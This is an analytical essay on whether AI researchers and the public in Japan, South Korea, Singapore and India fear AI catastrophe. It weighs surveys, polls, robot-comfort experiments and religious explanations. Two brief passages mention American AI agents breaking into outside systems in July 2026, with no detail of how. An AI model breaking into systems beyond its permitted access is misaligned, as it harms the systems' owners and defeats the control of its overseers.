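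This finding is weak evidence about the four countries, though it is often quoted to show that Asian researchers are more optimistic. The survey assigned people to regions by where they took their first degree, so a Tsinghua University graduate working in California counted as Asian. China and the United States had the most respondents, with medians of 28 and 76 years respectively. Chinese graduates may therefore account for much of the Asian figure.

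The wording of the question also made a bigger difference than geography. When the researchers asked about machines that could carry out every occupation, instead of every task, the average estimate rose from 45 years to 122. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so respondents did not hold precise views about the date.

Nor does an early date imply a good outcome. The survey separately asked people to assume that such machines would exist and to judge the long-run effects. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Suppose an Asian and a North American researcher both accept that 5%, and each agrees with their region's average on timing. The first would put the chance that people build such machines by 2046, and that the result is extremely bad, at

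0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%.

The second person would give a lower figure because she thinks such machines are less likely to exist by 2046. If the two groups had agreed on how dangerous the machines would be, the Asian respondents would have had more reason to worry about the near future. The difference in timing does not show whether they agreed.

AI Impacts repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that respondents on average gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, about the date Asian respondents had given seven years earlier. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, so assigning some probability to disaster is much more common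 than signing a statement about it. Because these figures combine respondents from all countries, they cannot show whether researchers in the four countries are more worried than those elsewhere.

### Why someone who agrees might not sign

Suppose that half the AI researchers in a country share the extinction concern, that one in 50 of those who share it signs a statement, and that nobody else does. If a particular researcher has not signed, the probability that she shares the concern is

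(0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5) ≈ 49.5%.

Learning that she did not sign changes the estimate by only half a percentage point. The numbers are invented, but the change is similarly small whenever few of the people who share the concern sign. A low national total is also weak evidence unless people who share the concern are equally likely to sign in different countries, and there are several reasons to think they are not.

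Personal networks have left a visible trace on the extinction statement. Shin, Oh and a third KAIST professor, Dae-Shik Kim, stand next to one another on the list. So do the two Indian professors, and four of the eight Japanese signatories appear within seven consecutive entries. If the 18 names were scattered at random among 690, one would expect

18 × 17 ÷ 690 ≈ 0.4

pairs of neighbours. There are five, each from a single country. The organisers may have grouped some names themselves, but the likeliest explanation is that colleagues recruited one another or that somebody approached them together. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. It also put a form on its website, so an invitation was not strictly necessary. A researcher still had to hear about the statement and think her name would matter.

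Language is only a small obstacle to signing the extinction statement, which is one English sentence, because machine-learning researchers already write their papers in English. It has more effect on which warnings outsiders notice. In April 2023, a month before the extinction statement, David Farber and Shumpei Kumon (2023) published *AI の開発・利活用政策についての共同提言*, a Japanese-language joint proposal on AI policy. They welcomed further development but warned that the risks were as large as the technology's potential, and they called for continuous risk analysis and international cooperation. Neither man signed the extinction statement, and their proposal is not about extinction, but it is a public warning about AI risk that a count of signatures on English-language statements would miss.

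Scientists may also prefer a milder text. *The Tokyo Statement*, from the University of Tokyo, calls for cooperation instead of competition and says that AI should be "demonstrably safe, reliable and robust". Someone worried about loss of control could sign it because this wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, but so could someone concerned only about faulty products.

Employers can also discourage scientists from signing, but this does not explain most of the missing names. Farber and Kumon stated at the top of their proposal that the views were personal. India's conduct rules forbid central government staff to criticise official policy in public, and a serving Singaporean official like Wong would be unlikely to join a campaign on a subject she helps to regulate. However, the extinction statement does not criticise any government, and many of the researchers who could have signed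 it work for universities or companies. Even a formal advisory role did not stop Seoin Baek of Hanyang University, who signed the red lines call as a member of South Korea's presidential committee on AI strategy.

Asian academics do sign petitions, so a general reluctance to sign is an even weaker explanation. More than 10,000 Japanese scholars signed a protest against the government's security bills in 2015. Over 1,000 Indian scientists and scholars opposed a citizenship bill in 2019, and thousands of South Korean professors called for President Yoon Suk Yeol to resign in late 2024. Those campaigns concerned urgent national disputes, and local colleagues collected the signatures. The extinction statement came from a San Francisco non-profit that few researchers in Osaka or Chennai had reason to know.

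## What does the public in the four countries think?

People in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India are on the whole less worried about AI than Americans. Most have mixed feelings, though, and in Japan concern outweighs excitement. The large international polls mostly ask about AI in general or in daily life, so they are weak evidence of what people think about extinction or loss of control. The results also depend on which answers pollsters offer and whom they can reach, most of all in India.

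### Pew's question about daily life

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 25 countries in 2025, including Japan, South Korea and India but not Singapore. Interviewers questioned 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April, by telephone in Japan and South Korea and face to face in India (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). The American answers to the questions below come from 5,023 members of a standing panel, surveyed in June.

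The interviewers first described AI as something "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard about it. They then asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel. The answers, in per cent, come from Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025):

| | Japan | South Korea | India | United States |
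|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 16 | 22 | 16 | 10 |
| More concerned than excited | 28 | 16 | 19 | 50 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 55 | 61 | 39 | 38 |
| Did not know or refused | 1 | 1 | 26 | 1 |

Of the 25 countries, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly concerned about AI, while the United States and Italy had the largest. But 77% of Koreans were at least as concerned as they were excited, compared with 88% of Americans, so it would be misleading to describe Koreans as carefree about AI. The gap between the two countries is 11 percentage points on this measure, compared with 34 when only mainly concerned people are counted.

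The words "daily life" also make people think of phones, shops and offices, so someone who fears that an AI system will escape human control can truthfully answer that AI in daily life excites her.

### What happens without a middle answer

Google paid the polling company Ipsos to ask a similar question in 21 countries, including all four discussed here. According to Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Survey*, about 1,000 adults in each country answered online between 22 September and 10 October 2025. The question was "When you think about AI, are you more…?" Respondents had to lean one way or the other, because none of the four possible answers was neutral. The results are again in per cent:

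| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about the possibilities | 10 | 19 | 11 | 31 | 6 |
| Mostly excited, somewhat concerned | 34 | 46 | 45 | 38 | 27 |
| Mostly concerned, somewhat excited | 31 | 28 | 29 | 22 | 34 |
| Concerned about the risks | 24 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 32 |

South Koreans leaned towards excitement about AI over concern by 65% to 34%, Singaporeans by 56% to 43% and Indians by 69% to 31%. The Japanese leaned towards concern by 55% to 44%. Pew also surveyed three of these countries. Among people who took a side, Koreans again leaned towards excitement and the Japanese towards concern, but Indians, unlike in the first poll, leaned towards concern.

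The comparison helps address a common objection to polls in East Asia. Psychologists have repeatedly found that Japanese respondents choose the midpoint of rating scales more often than Americans do. If that tendency affected Pew's poll, the 55% of Japanese and 61% of Koreans who said they were equally concerned and excited about AI may include many people who were avoiding a firm answer.

Other answers in the Google poll fit this explanation. Ipsos asked how AI was affecting things such as work, learning, medicine and decisions, on a scale from "major positive impact" to "major negative impact" with "no impact" in the middle. On each of eight such subjects, Japan had the highest share of "no impact" answers of all 21 countries, ranging from 23% to 32%, compared with 6% to 12% in the United States. Americans more often said they did not know, so some unsure people in Japan may have chosen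 "no impact" instead. But the answer may also have been sincere, because only 46% of Japanese respondents had used an AI tool in the past year, the lowest share in the poll.

People outside East Asia often choose middle answers too. In Pew's survey, 53% of Germans chose the equal answer, almost as many as in Japan. Google's question offered no neutral answer, and 74% of Poles chose one of the two milder answers, the same share as in South Korea and Singapore. Many Americans also take the middle option when pollsters offer one, as *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* notes in a review of earlier polls.

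A tendency to choose the middle answer may therefore make Koreans look more undecided than they are. But it cannot explain why so few are mainly worried, because they still leaned towards excitement when they had to choose.

### Why Japan can look both calm and unimpressed

Ipsos also runs its own yearly survey, the AI Monitor, which measures excitement and nervousness separately, so the same person can report both. Ipsos (2026) found that 79% of Indians were excited and 63% were nervous, compared with 61% and 58% of Singaporeans. In South Korea, 74% were excited. Both feelings were less common in Japan.

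That result supports two opposite headlines. A writer could quote the survey correctly and report either that the Japanese are at ease with AI, by looking only at nervousness, or that they have little enthusiasm for it, by looking only at excitement.

The pattern extends beyond these two feelings. *Public Opinion* (2026), from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), charts how many people in more than 30 countries agree with eight statements about AI, on topics such as understanding, trust, excitement and nervousness. Japan consistently has some of the lowest rates of agreement. If people in one country are less inclined to agree with any statement in a poll, they will seem less nervous, less hopeful and less well informed than people elsewhere, whatever they think of AI.

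Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of people in one country agree that AI excites them and 40% that it makes them nervous, while in another country 70% agree with each. The two feelings are equally common within each country, but the second country looks much more nervous if only the answers about nervousness are compared. A forced choice between excitement and concern is safer because people have to pick one. On Google's forced-choice question, Japan was the only one of the four countries where more people chose concern than excitement. The evidence that the Japanese are unworried about AI is therefore weaker than the evidence that they expect little from it.

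Their low scores may also reflect real indifference, since people who rarely think about a technology have little reason to be excited or frightened by it. Half of the Japanese respondents in the Google poll were not very interested, or not interested at all, in learning about AI, compared with 19% in South Korea, 15% in Singapore and 9% in India.

South Korea shows why excitement is also a poor measure of optimism. Only 14% of Koreans in the AI Monitor expected AI to improve the wider job market, and 55% expected AI to make it worse, so many of those excited by AI must have doubted that it would help workers.

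### Which Indians answer the polls

Only 46% of Indians told Pew that they had heard or read anything about AI, while 35% had heard nothing and 19% did not answer. Yet 74% then said how the spread of AI made them feel, so at least 28% of the sample expressed a feeling about AI without having said that they had heard or read about it. They may have been reacting to the interviewer's one-sentence description of AI.

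The missing answers also make India look less worried than it may be. Among Indians who answered the question on excitement and concern (26% did not), 22% were mainly excited, 26% mainly concerned and 53% equally excited and concerned, which is close to Japan's figures. The people who answered probably differ from those who did not, so this is not an estimate for the whole country. But it does show that the 19% mainly concerned in Pew's table doesn't prove that Indians are unusually confident in AI.

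Online polls tend to overstate how familiar Indians are with AI. In the Google poll, 86% of Indian respondents said they had used an AI tool in the past year, although Pew had found only months earlier that fewer than half of Indian adults had heard of AI. AI use in India was growing fast, but hardly fast enough to explain the difference. Ipsos recruited its Indian respondents from online panels and by river sampling, which means inviting people who are already browsing other websites. Rural and less educated Indians are much less likely to receive such an invitation.

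The two polls rank Japan and India in opposite order. In Pew's survey, Japan had the largest share of people who had heard a lot about AI (53%) and India one of the smallest (14%). In the Google poll, India had the largest share who felt they knew a lot about AI tools (39%) and Japan the smallest (4%). The questions differ, since a person can hear a lot about AI without claiming to understand it. The samples also differ, since pensioners answering by telephone in Japan and office workers answering online in India represent very different parts of their countries' populations.

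A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that the online respondents represent only the 46% of Indians who had heard of AI. The 69% who leaned towards excitement would then make up

0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 32%

of Indian adults. The other 54% might turn out to be excited as well, but the poll could not show it. Online polls are less misleading in South Korea and Singapore, where nearly everyone uses the internet.

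Changes over time in India are similarly doubtful. Apeejay News reported that 65% of Indians were excited and 66% nervous in the 2025 AI Monitor, so excitement seems to have risen by 14 points within a year while nervousness fell slightly. Stanford HAI found that nervousness rose more sharply in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed. Opinion may have swung this way, or the mix of people Ipsos reached may have changed.

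### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew also asked how much people trusted particular countries to regulate AI effectively. In India 89% trusted their own country, the highest share in the survey, and 71% had "a lot" of trust. At least 43% of Indians therefore trusted their country to regulate AI without having said they had heard of it. Poushter and colleagues find that people who view a government favourably also tend to trust it on AI, so the Indian figure probably reflects confidence in the state more than opinions of its AI policy.

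Trust was lower elsewhere, at 55% in South Korea and 41% in Japan, where 39% had little or no trust and 21% were unsure. The Japanese trusted the United States as much as their own country, and South Koreans trusted it slightly more (58%). Only 7% of Japanese and 21% of South Koreans trusted China. These answers date from early 2025, before American export controls cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models and before American AI agents broke into outside systems.

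*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, asked about regulation more directly. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 70% of respondents thought AI regulation was needed, including a majority in almost every country, and 43% thought existing laws were adequate. In emerging economies, half thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks.

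Those results are evidence against the idea that people who expect benefits from AI want no rules. They are much weaker evidence that people want rules on frontier AI, because a respondent who wants regulation could be thinking of a law against deepfakes, which the four governments already favour, or of a shutdown requirement for advanced models. The international averages also do not show how strongly people in any one of the four countries want either kind of rule.

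### Questions about extinction and loss of control

The British research company Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Japan, Singapore and India but not South Korea. Zhang and Johnson describe the results in *AI becomes a top global concern* (22 June 2026). Just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The most common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced AI. Many people described a scenario in which AI "takes control".

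Scientists who sign statements are therefore not the only people who fear losing control of AI. But Zhang and Johnson report these fears for the 15 countries combined, including the United States, Britain and Germany, where people were especially pessimistic. India was among the countries where the most people expected AI to make society better. Indians who expect this may still fear losing control of AI, but the combined figures do not show how many do.

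Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, that asked directly about human extinction from AI. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues that mattered most to them. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction did not treat AI as a leading political issue.

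This is a clear example of the difference between belief and salience. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that a belief in extinction might not lead to action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate compounding growth, and cannot see how they fit into the scenario. None of these reasons applies to a threatened job. Some respondents may also have given a pollster a dramatic answer that they would not defend in conversation.

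The American result is useful for interpreting polls in Asia. Even if a future survey finds that a quarter of Koreans or Indians think human extinction from AI is likely, they may not want their government to act on it. Japanese voters may think it is possible even if they never name it among the issues that worry them.

Wording has a large effect here as well. *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database from the research group Ready Research, collects results from many surveys. Average agreement is 28% on questions about whether people perceive a risk of extinction, 49% on whether extinction or catastrophe concerns them, and 62% on concern over superintelligence and loss of control. The first group of questions covers two countries and the other two groups cover ten, so part of the difference may come from who answered. Wording still matters, because people can be concerned about something they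 consider unlikely, and loss of control is a broader fear than extinction.

Pew, Google and Public First all finished their interviews before American laboratories disclosed the break-ins of July 2026, so their results cannot show whether those incidents or the leaders' later warnings changed public opinion in the four countries.

### Does concern about catastrophe displace concern about present harms?

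Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about catastrophe reduce concern about present harms, but they ran their experiments only in the United States and Britain. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

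Participants read real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Hoes and Gilardi then measured concern in up to three ways, asking whether AI could cause a particular problem, how likely the problem was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. These answers can change separately, since someone may consider a catastrophe more serious after reading about it but no more likely.

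In the first experiment, headlines about catastrophe also raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the third experiment, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The best evidence for distraction is probably a chance result. In the second experiment, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which would matter if it were real. But the third experiment, with 60% more participants, found a negligible change in the other direction.

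In a statement from the University of Zurich, where she works, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Reading a few headlines on a single day is also much weaker exposure than years of speeches and news coverage. Repeated exposure might make people numb to the warnings or gradually change which problems they think of first.

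The result may not hold in Asia, though there is no strong reason to expect the opposite there. American participants had probably read a lot about both kinds of risk by 2024, while someone in rural India who has heard nothing about AI might base her view of it on the first five headlines she reads. In South Korea, where more than half of respondents to the AI Monitor expected a worse job market, worries about work may be too firmly established for a story about extinction to displace them. Researchers could test both guesses by repeating the experiment with local headlines in Hindi and Korean.

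Rating scales also let participants express strong concern about every risk at once. A participant can rate extinction and job losses nine out of ten each, but a ministry that can afford ten testers has to decide what they will test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. Both findings could be true, because a government may fund work on only one of two dangers that worry the public equally. In South Korea and India, where safety receives well under 1% of the main AI budgets, both kinds of safety work lose far more money to chips and models than they could lose to each other.

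## Are people in Japan and South Korea more at ease with robots?

Japanese people seem more at ease than Americans with robots that closely resemble humans, but researchers have not shown that they like robots more in general. There is much less evidence about South Koreans. Commentators often cite this supposed ease to explain why the two countries worry less about advanced AI, but someone can enjoy having a robot at home and still doubt that people will always be able to control a powerful system.

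### Spirits in objects and robots as heroes

The usual explanation begins with religion. Shinto, Japan's native religion, grew out of animism, the belief that spirits can inhabit objects. If a stone or a tree can have a spirit, perhaps a robot can too. Buddhism also separates humans from the rest of nature less sharply than Christianity does. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that robots, like people, could realise their Buddha-nature, the capacity for enlightenment. *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) contrasts these ideas with the biblical teaching that God made humans in his own image, which can make building a humanlike machine look like an attempt to take God's place.

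The other half of the explanation is popular culture. Osamu Tezuka's comic-book hero Astro Boy, created in 1951, is a robot boy who feels emotions and fights injustice. Doraemon, a robot cat from the future, has looked after a hapless schoolboy in comics and cartoons since about 1970. On this account, Japanese children learn from such stories to see machines as companions, while American children learn to see them as rivals from stories like *The Terminator*.

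The contrast is too simple, because in Tezuka's *Phoenix* computers that govern humanity's last cities start a nuclear war, while American children grew up with R2-D2 and WALL-E. Few Japanese people today take Shinto literally. MacDorman and colleagues recall that in earlier interviews, Japanese researchers often gave animism as a reason for their country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing in it. Religious ideas can still influence people who no longer hold them, but that possibility makes the religious explanation harder to test. The explanation also fits South Korea less well, because Shinto is not a Korean religion and the argument there has to rest on Buddhism, Confucianism or local shamanism.

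### Do the Japanese like robots more?

Early surveys found no special fondness for robots in Japan. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) compared Japanese, Chinese and Dutch participants and found the Japanese significantly more concerned about what robots might do to society. The paper suggested that people who see many robots also know more about their shortcomings.

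*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) extended the comparison to 467 people from seven countries, including 135 from Japan but none from South Korea, Singapore or India. Participants rated 14 statements about robots from 1 to 5, and higher scores meant more negative attitudes. Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots, at 1.49, while the Japanese scored 1.75 and the Germans 2.10.

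The researchers again concluded that the Japanese were worried about robots' effect on society. Their overall averages seem to contradict this, because Japan's score for social worry, 2.63, was the third lowest of the seven. The likely reason is that 81 of the 135 Japanese participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, whose members liked robots more. The paper also gives separate averages for members and non-members. Its labels for these appear to be in the wrong order, but the figures match the overall averages if the 54 Japanese non-members scored 3.17 and the 81 members 2.27:

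(54 × 3.17 + 81 × 2.27) ÷ 135 = 2.63.

On this reading, the Japanese non-members were the third most worried group, after the Mexicans and Germans. These participants came mainly from universities, so they do not represent Japan as a whole. But if Japanese people generally loved robots, that should have shown up in this group too.

### An indirect test

People may tell a researcher what they think their culture expects of them. To avoid this, MacDorman and colleagues used an implicit-association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words with two keys. In one round, participants press the same key for robots and pleasant words. In another, they press the same key for humans and pleasant words. Participants who are faster in the second round associate humans more closely than robots with pleasant things. A second test replaced the words with pictures of weapons and harmless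 objects.

The researchers recruited 479 American staff at Indiana University and 237 Japanese staff at Osaka University. Since 95% of the Japanese participants were men, the fairest comparison is between the men. Men in both countries associated pleasant words more closely with humans than with robots, by the same margin (0.40 on the test's scale). They also associated weapons more closely with robots than with humans, although this effect was smaller in Japan (0.15, compared with 0.23 in the United States).

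The questionnaires showed small differences in the expected direction. Japanese men felt slightly warmer towards robots than American men did, but both groups preferred people. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), the Japanese men averaged −1.76 and the Americans −2.23.

These results are good evidence against the idea of a robot-loving nation, at least among academics. They are weaker evidence of what people believe, because someone can pick up an association from films or the news without agreeing with it. The link with weapons may be stronger in the United States because more of its robotics funding has gone to defence.

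### Comfort with humanlike robots

A clearer difference appears when the robot looks or behaves like a person. For *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots* (2022), Castelo and Sarvary ran three online experiments with a total of 1,189 American and Japanese participants. Participants saw a picture and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel during an interaction. Castelo and Sarvary converted these ratings into a comfort score from 0 to 10.

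| Experiment | What participants saw | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jibo, which barely resembles a human | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| 1 | Kuri, which resembles a human slightly | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| 1 | Nadine, with humanlike skin and hair | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| 2 | A woman | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| 2 | The same woman, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| 2 | Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| 2 | Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
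| 3 | Pepper, said to have no emotional abilities | 6.78 | 5.02 |
| 3 | Pepper, said to understand and express emotions | 5.86 | 5.64 |

In the second experiment, which isolated the effect of the label, calling the woman in the photograph a robot lowered Americans' comfort by 3.74 points and Japanese comfort by 1.74. In the third, emotional abilities made Americans less comfortable with Pepper, a robot for shops, hotels and hospitals. They made the Japanese somewhat more comfortable, but still no more comfortable than the Americans. In the first experiment, Americans were significantly more comfortable than the Japanese with the two robots that looked least human.

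Castelo and Sarvary also found some support for the animism explanation. When asked how far robots have a soul, on a scale from 0 to 10, Japanese participants averaged 2.93 and Americans 0.71. The Japanese average is still well below the middle of the scale, which suggests that most of the Japanese participants doubted that robots have souls. Among the Japanese who read about the emotional Pepper, those who saw robots as more lifelike tended to be more comfortable with it. The correlation was 0.32, so seeing robots as lifelike accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in comfort (0.32² ≈ 0.10).

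Kamide et al. (2024) connect the result to researcher Frédéric Kaplan's idea that Japanese culture treats the natural and the artificial as continuous, whereas Western societies separate them. But the finding is uncertain. *Perceived Comfortableness of Anthropomorphized Robots in U.S. and Japan* (2017) reports an experiment in which Americans who read a story about a robot with humanlike features rated it more comfortable and more controllable than Japanese readers did. All these participants reacted to pictures or descriptions, and might feel differently in front of a real machine.

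### Chatbots and other kinds of AI

More recent work has moved from robots to chatbots. Folk, Wu and Heine (2025), in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, surveyed 675 students in Canada, then 984 adults in Japan, China and the United States. Participants said how much they would enjoy a conversation with a chatbot, and how they felt about somebody else becoming emotionally attached to one. In both studies, the East Asian participants were more favourable than the others. In the second, their greater tendency to attribute human qualities to technology statistically explained the difference.

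However, the students' answers fit poorly with the explanation from Shinto and Buddhism. Students with East Asian and European backgrounds did not differ significantly in animist beliefs, but they did differ in how readily they attributed human qualities to things. People may therefore treat a chatbot as humanlike without believing that objects have spirits. Both groups still expected to enjoy talking to a friend much more than to a chatbot.

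Familiarity is another possible cause. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* offers history, religion and exposure as explanations for differences between Asians and Westerners. Folk and colleagues measured exposure to advanced technology in their second study, and PsyPost reports that this exposure did not fully account for the difference.

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Ge, Xu and colleagues showed each participant one of six imaginary systems, such as an AI that manages a home or a factory, and asked how important it was for people to control what it did. The 116 Chinese participants averaged 3.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.21 for 127 European Americans and 4.08 for 105 African Americans. The Chinese participants cared more about feeling connected to the AI. Of the Chinese participants, 76% chose an AI with autonomy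 over one with little, compared with 28% of the European Americans and 48% of the African Americans.

Ge and colleagues begin with a Japanese film in which a robot comforts a dying woman, but they surveyed nobody in Japan. Their explanation, which is broader than animism, is that many Chinese people see themselves as part of their surroundings and accept being influenced by them, while European Americans prefer to act on their surroundings. This might also apply in Japan or South Korea, but we can't tell from a sample of Chinese adults.

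### Koreans, Singaporeans and Indians

Researchers often write about "East Asians" after studying only Chinese or Japanese people. *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) describes a recent example, a study in which Chinese users accepted a chatbot whatever its style of conversation, while Americans disliked its emojis. We can't draw conclusions about Koreans from that comparison.

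The few findings about Koreans suggest caution in grouping them with the Japanese. Castelo and Sarvary cite an earlier survey in which Japanese participants were more likely than Koreans or Americans to assume that robots have autonomy and emotions. If that is right, the two countries differ on the belief that supposedly makes East Asians comfortable with robots. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* tests the animism explanation on people from South Korea, Japan, Germany and the United States, but it combines the Koreans and Japanese into one group, so its results cannot show whether they differ. Kim and Yoo (2021), in *Cross-cultural comparison of preferences for the external appearance of artificial intelligence agents*, studied 823 people in five countries, including South Korea, but asked about the look of an assistant in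 a self-driving car.

None of the main experiments on comfort with robots and chatbots sampled people in Singapore or India. *Imagining Others' Minds*, a paper about children's role play, cites a study in which adults in India and China anthropomorphised more than American adults. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), researchers at Singapore Management University tested whether regular friendly conversations with an AI companion change people's attitudes, but the results would not show whether Singaporeans were more at ease with AI to begin with.

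### Did the state and industry make Japan's robot culture?

The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues in *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2018) that the Japanese state and companies did much to create the country's robot culture. One of her main examples is Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan that imagined daily life in 2025 through a fictional family, the Inobes, who share their home with a robot. Robertson sees the plan as using advanced technology to support a conservative idea of the family, in which the robot helps with housework and care so that the household can otherwise stay much as it was. In her account, ministries fund such robots, companies display them, and journalists present the resulting robot culture as a national trait.

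MacDorman and colleagues found in their tests that Japanese and American academics felt much the same about robots, so they look for the causes of Japan's robot boom in its economy and government policy, including plans to use robots to ease labour shortages. Japanese firms that automated tended to retrain workers instead of dismissing them, which gave employees less reason to fear the machines. The researchers also report Sara Kiesler's suggestion that the industry drives its own growth, because the many robotics engineers Japan trained for its factories went on to look for new uses for their skills.

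This explanation is easier to apply to South Korea than one based on Shinto, because the Korean state has also promoted robots, including through a special law in 2008. It is also easier to check, because there are records of plans and budgets. But those records are better evidence of what officials wanted people to feel than of whether they succeeded. The state and popular culture may also have reinforced each other. For example, it is easier for a ministry to persuade people to accept household robots in a country where Astro Boy is already popular.

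### From comfort to control

Even if later studies confirmed that Japanese and Korean people are more comfortable with humanlike machines, it would not follow that they are less likely to believe that people could lose control of AI. A woman in a care home may enjoy the company of a robot seal and also think that an AI running the power grid could escape human control. Her comfort with a machine she can see and switch off need not affect her judgement of a much more capable system, which may have no body and which she may never encounter.

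The experiments hardly touch on catastrophic risk. The closest they come is a statement that robots will dominate society in the future, which appears in the social worries section of the questionnaire Bartneck and colleagues used. Japanese participants in the 2005 study were more worried on that section than Chinese and Dutch participants, contrary to the popular claim that the Japanese are more at ease with robots. But the section's score also covers other worries, such as robots' influence on children, so it doesn't specifically measure fear of losing control. Japanese respondents in national polls also lean towards concern about AI when they have to choose.

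Believing that machines have minds could make loss of control seem more plausible. In Castelo and Sarvary's study, Japanese participants were more willing than American participants to say that robots have minds of their own. That belief may make a robot seem like better company, but it may also make it seem natural that a robot could want something its owner does not. The technical argument for loss of control does not depend on machines having minds.

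The Chinese participants in Ge and colleagues' study wanted less control over AI, but they still rated human control above the middle of the scale. The AI systems in the study managed homes, lessons and wildlife, where a mistake would rarely threaten many lives. The same people might answer differently about an AI with access to weapons.

Comfort with AI may affect what people do with it more than what they believe about it. The 2025 Singapore Consensus warned that people might hand over control passively. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz compared moral judgements of robots in Japan and the United States. According to Castelo and Sarvary's summary, the Japanese were more willing to let robots intervene in moral dilemmas. If people who feel at ease with machines also delegate more decisions to them, a comfortable society could be more exposed to loss of control, whether or not its citizens think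 it likely.

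## Does fear of AI extinction come from Western religion?

Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world have influenced how some Western engineers write about AI, especially about immortality. It is harder to show that these ideas explain the fear of extinction, because believers in an apocalypse expect a better world to follow, and extinction would leave humanity without one. India and Japan also have old traditions about the end of an age, and modern stories about machines that turn on people. Even if we knew exactly where the fear came from, we would still not know whether AI is dangerous.

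People who trace the fear to religion rely on some or all of these steps:

1. Stories of AI doom have the same structure as the Jewish and Christian apocalypse.
2. They have this structure because they descend from it.
3. Asian traditions contain nothing like it.
4. The fear is therefore a product of culture and not a response to evidence.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, goes almost directly from the first step to the last, concluding from the similarities that AI warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent writing in Asia Times, contrasts Western fear with Asian calm, though he attributes the fear more to Hollywood and Western philosophy than to the Bible.

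### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Most of the evidence for a religious structure comes from *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), by the American scholar of religion Robert Geraci. He compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian texts and found that in both, the writers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies.

His main examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both expected computers to improve exponentially until they equalled and then far surpassed people. People would keep up by copying their minds into machines. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) presents this as a conflict between mind and body, in which the body is at fault because it learns slowly and dies. Intelligence would eventually spread across the universe,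 an event Moravec called the "Mind Fire".

Some of the parallels are specific. Geraci (2010) notes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that both men expected future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Kurzweil described his work as a "spiritual quest". Yet almost all the writers in this group reject the God of Judaism and Christianity.

Geraci (2016) then compared India with the United States in *A tale of two futures*, drawing on interviews and observations in both countries. American Christians had long seen technical progress as part of a history that runs in one direction, towards a final conflict and the New Jerusalem. American technology enthusiasts kept this one-directional history but replaced the New Jerusalem with the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence transforms life. Many Indians see history as a cycle in which the present age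 ends with a return to the first and best one. Geraci expects science and technology to be central to how they imagine that return.

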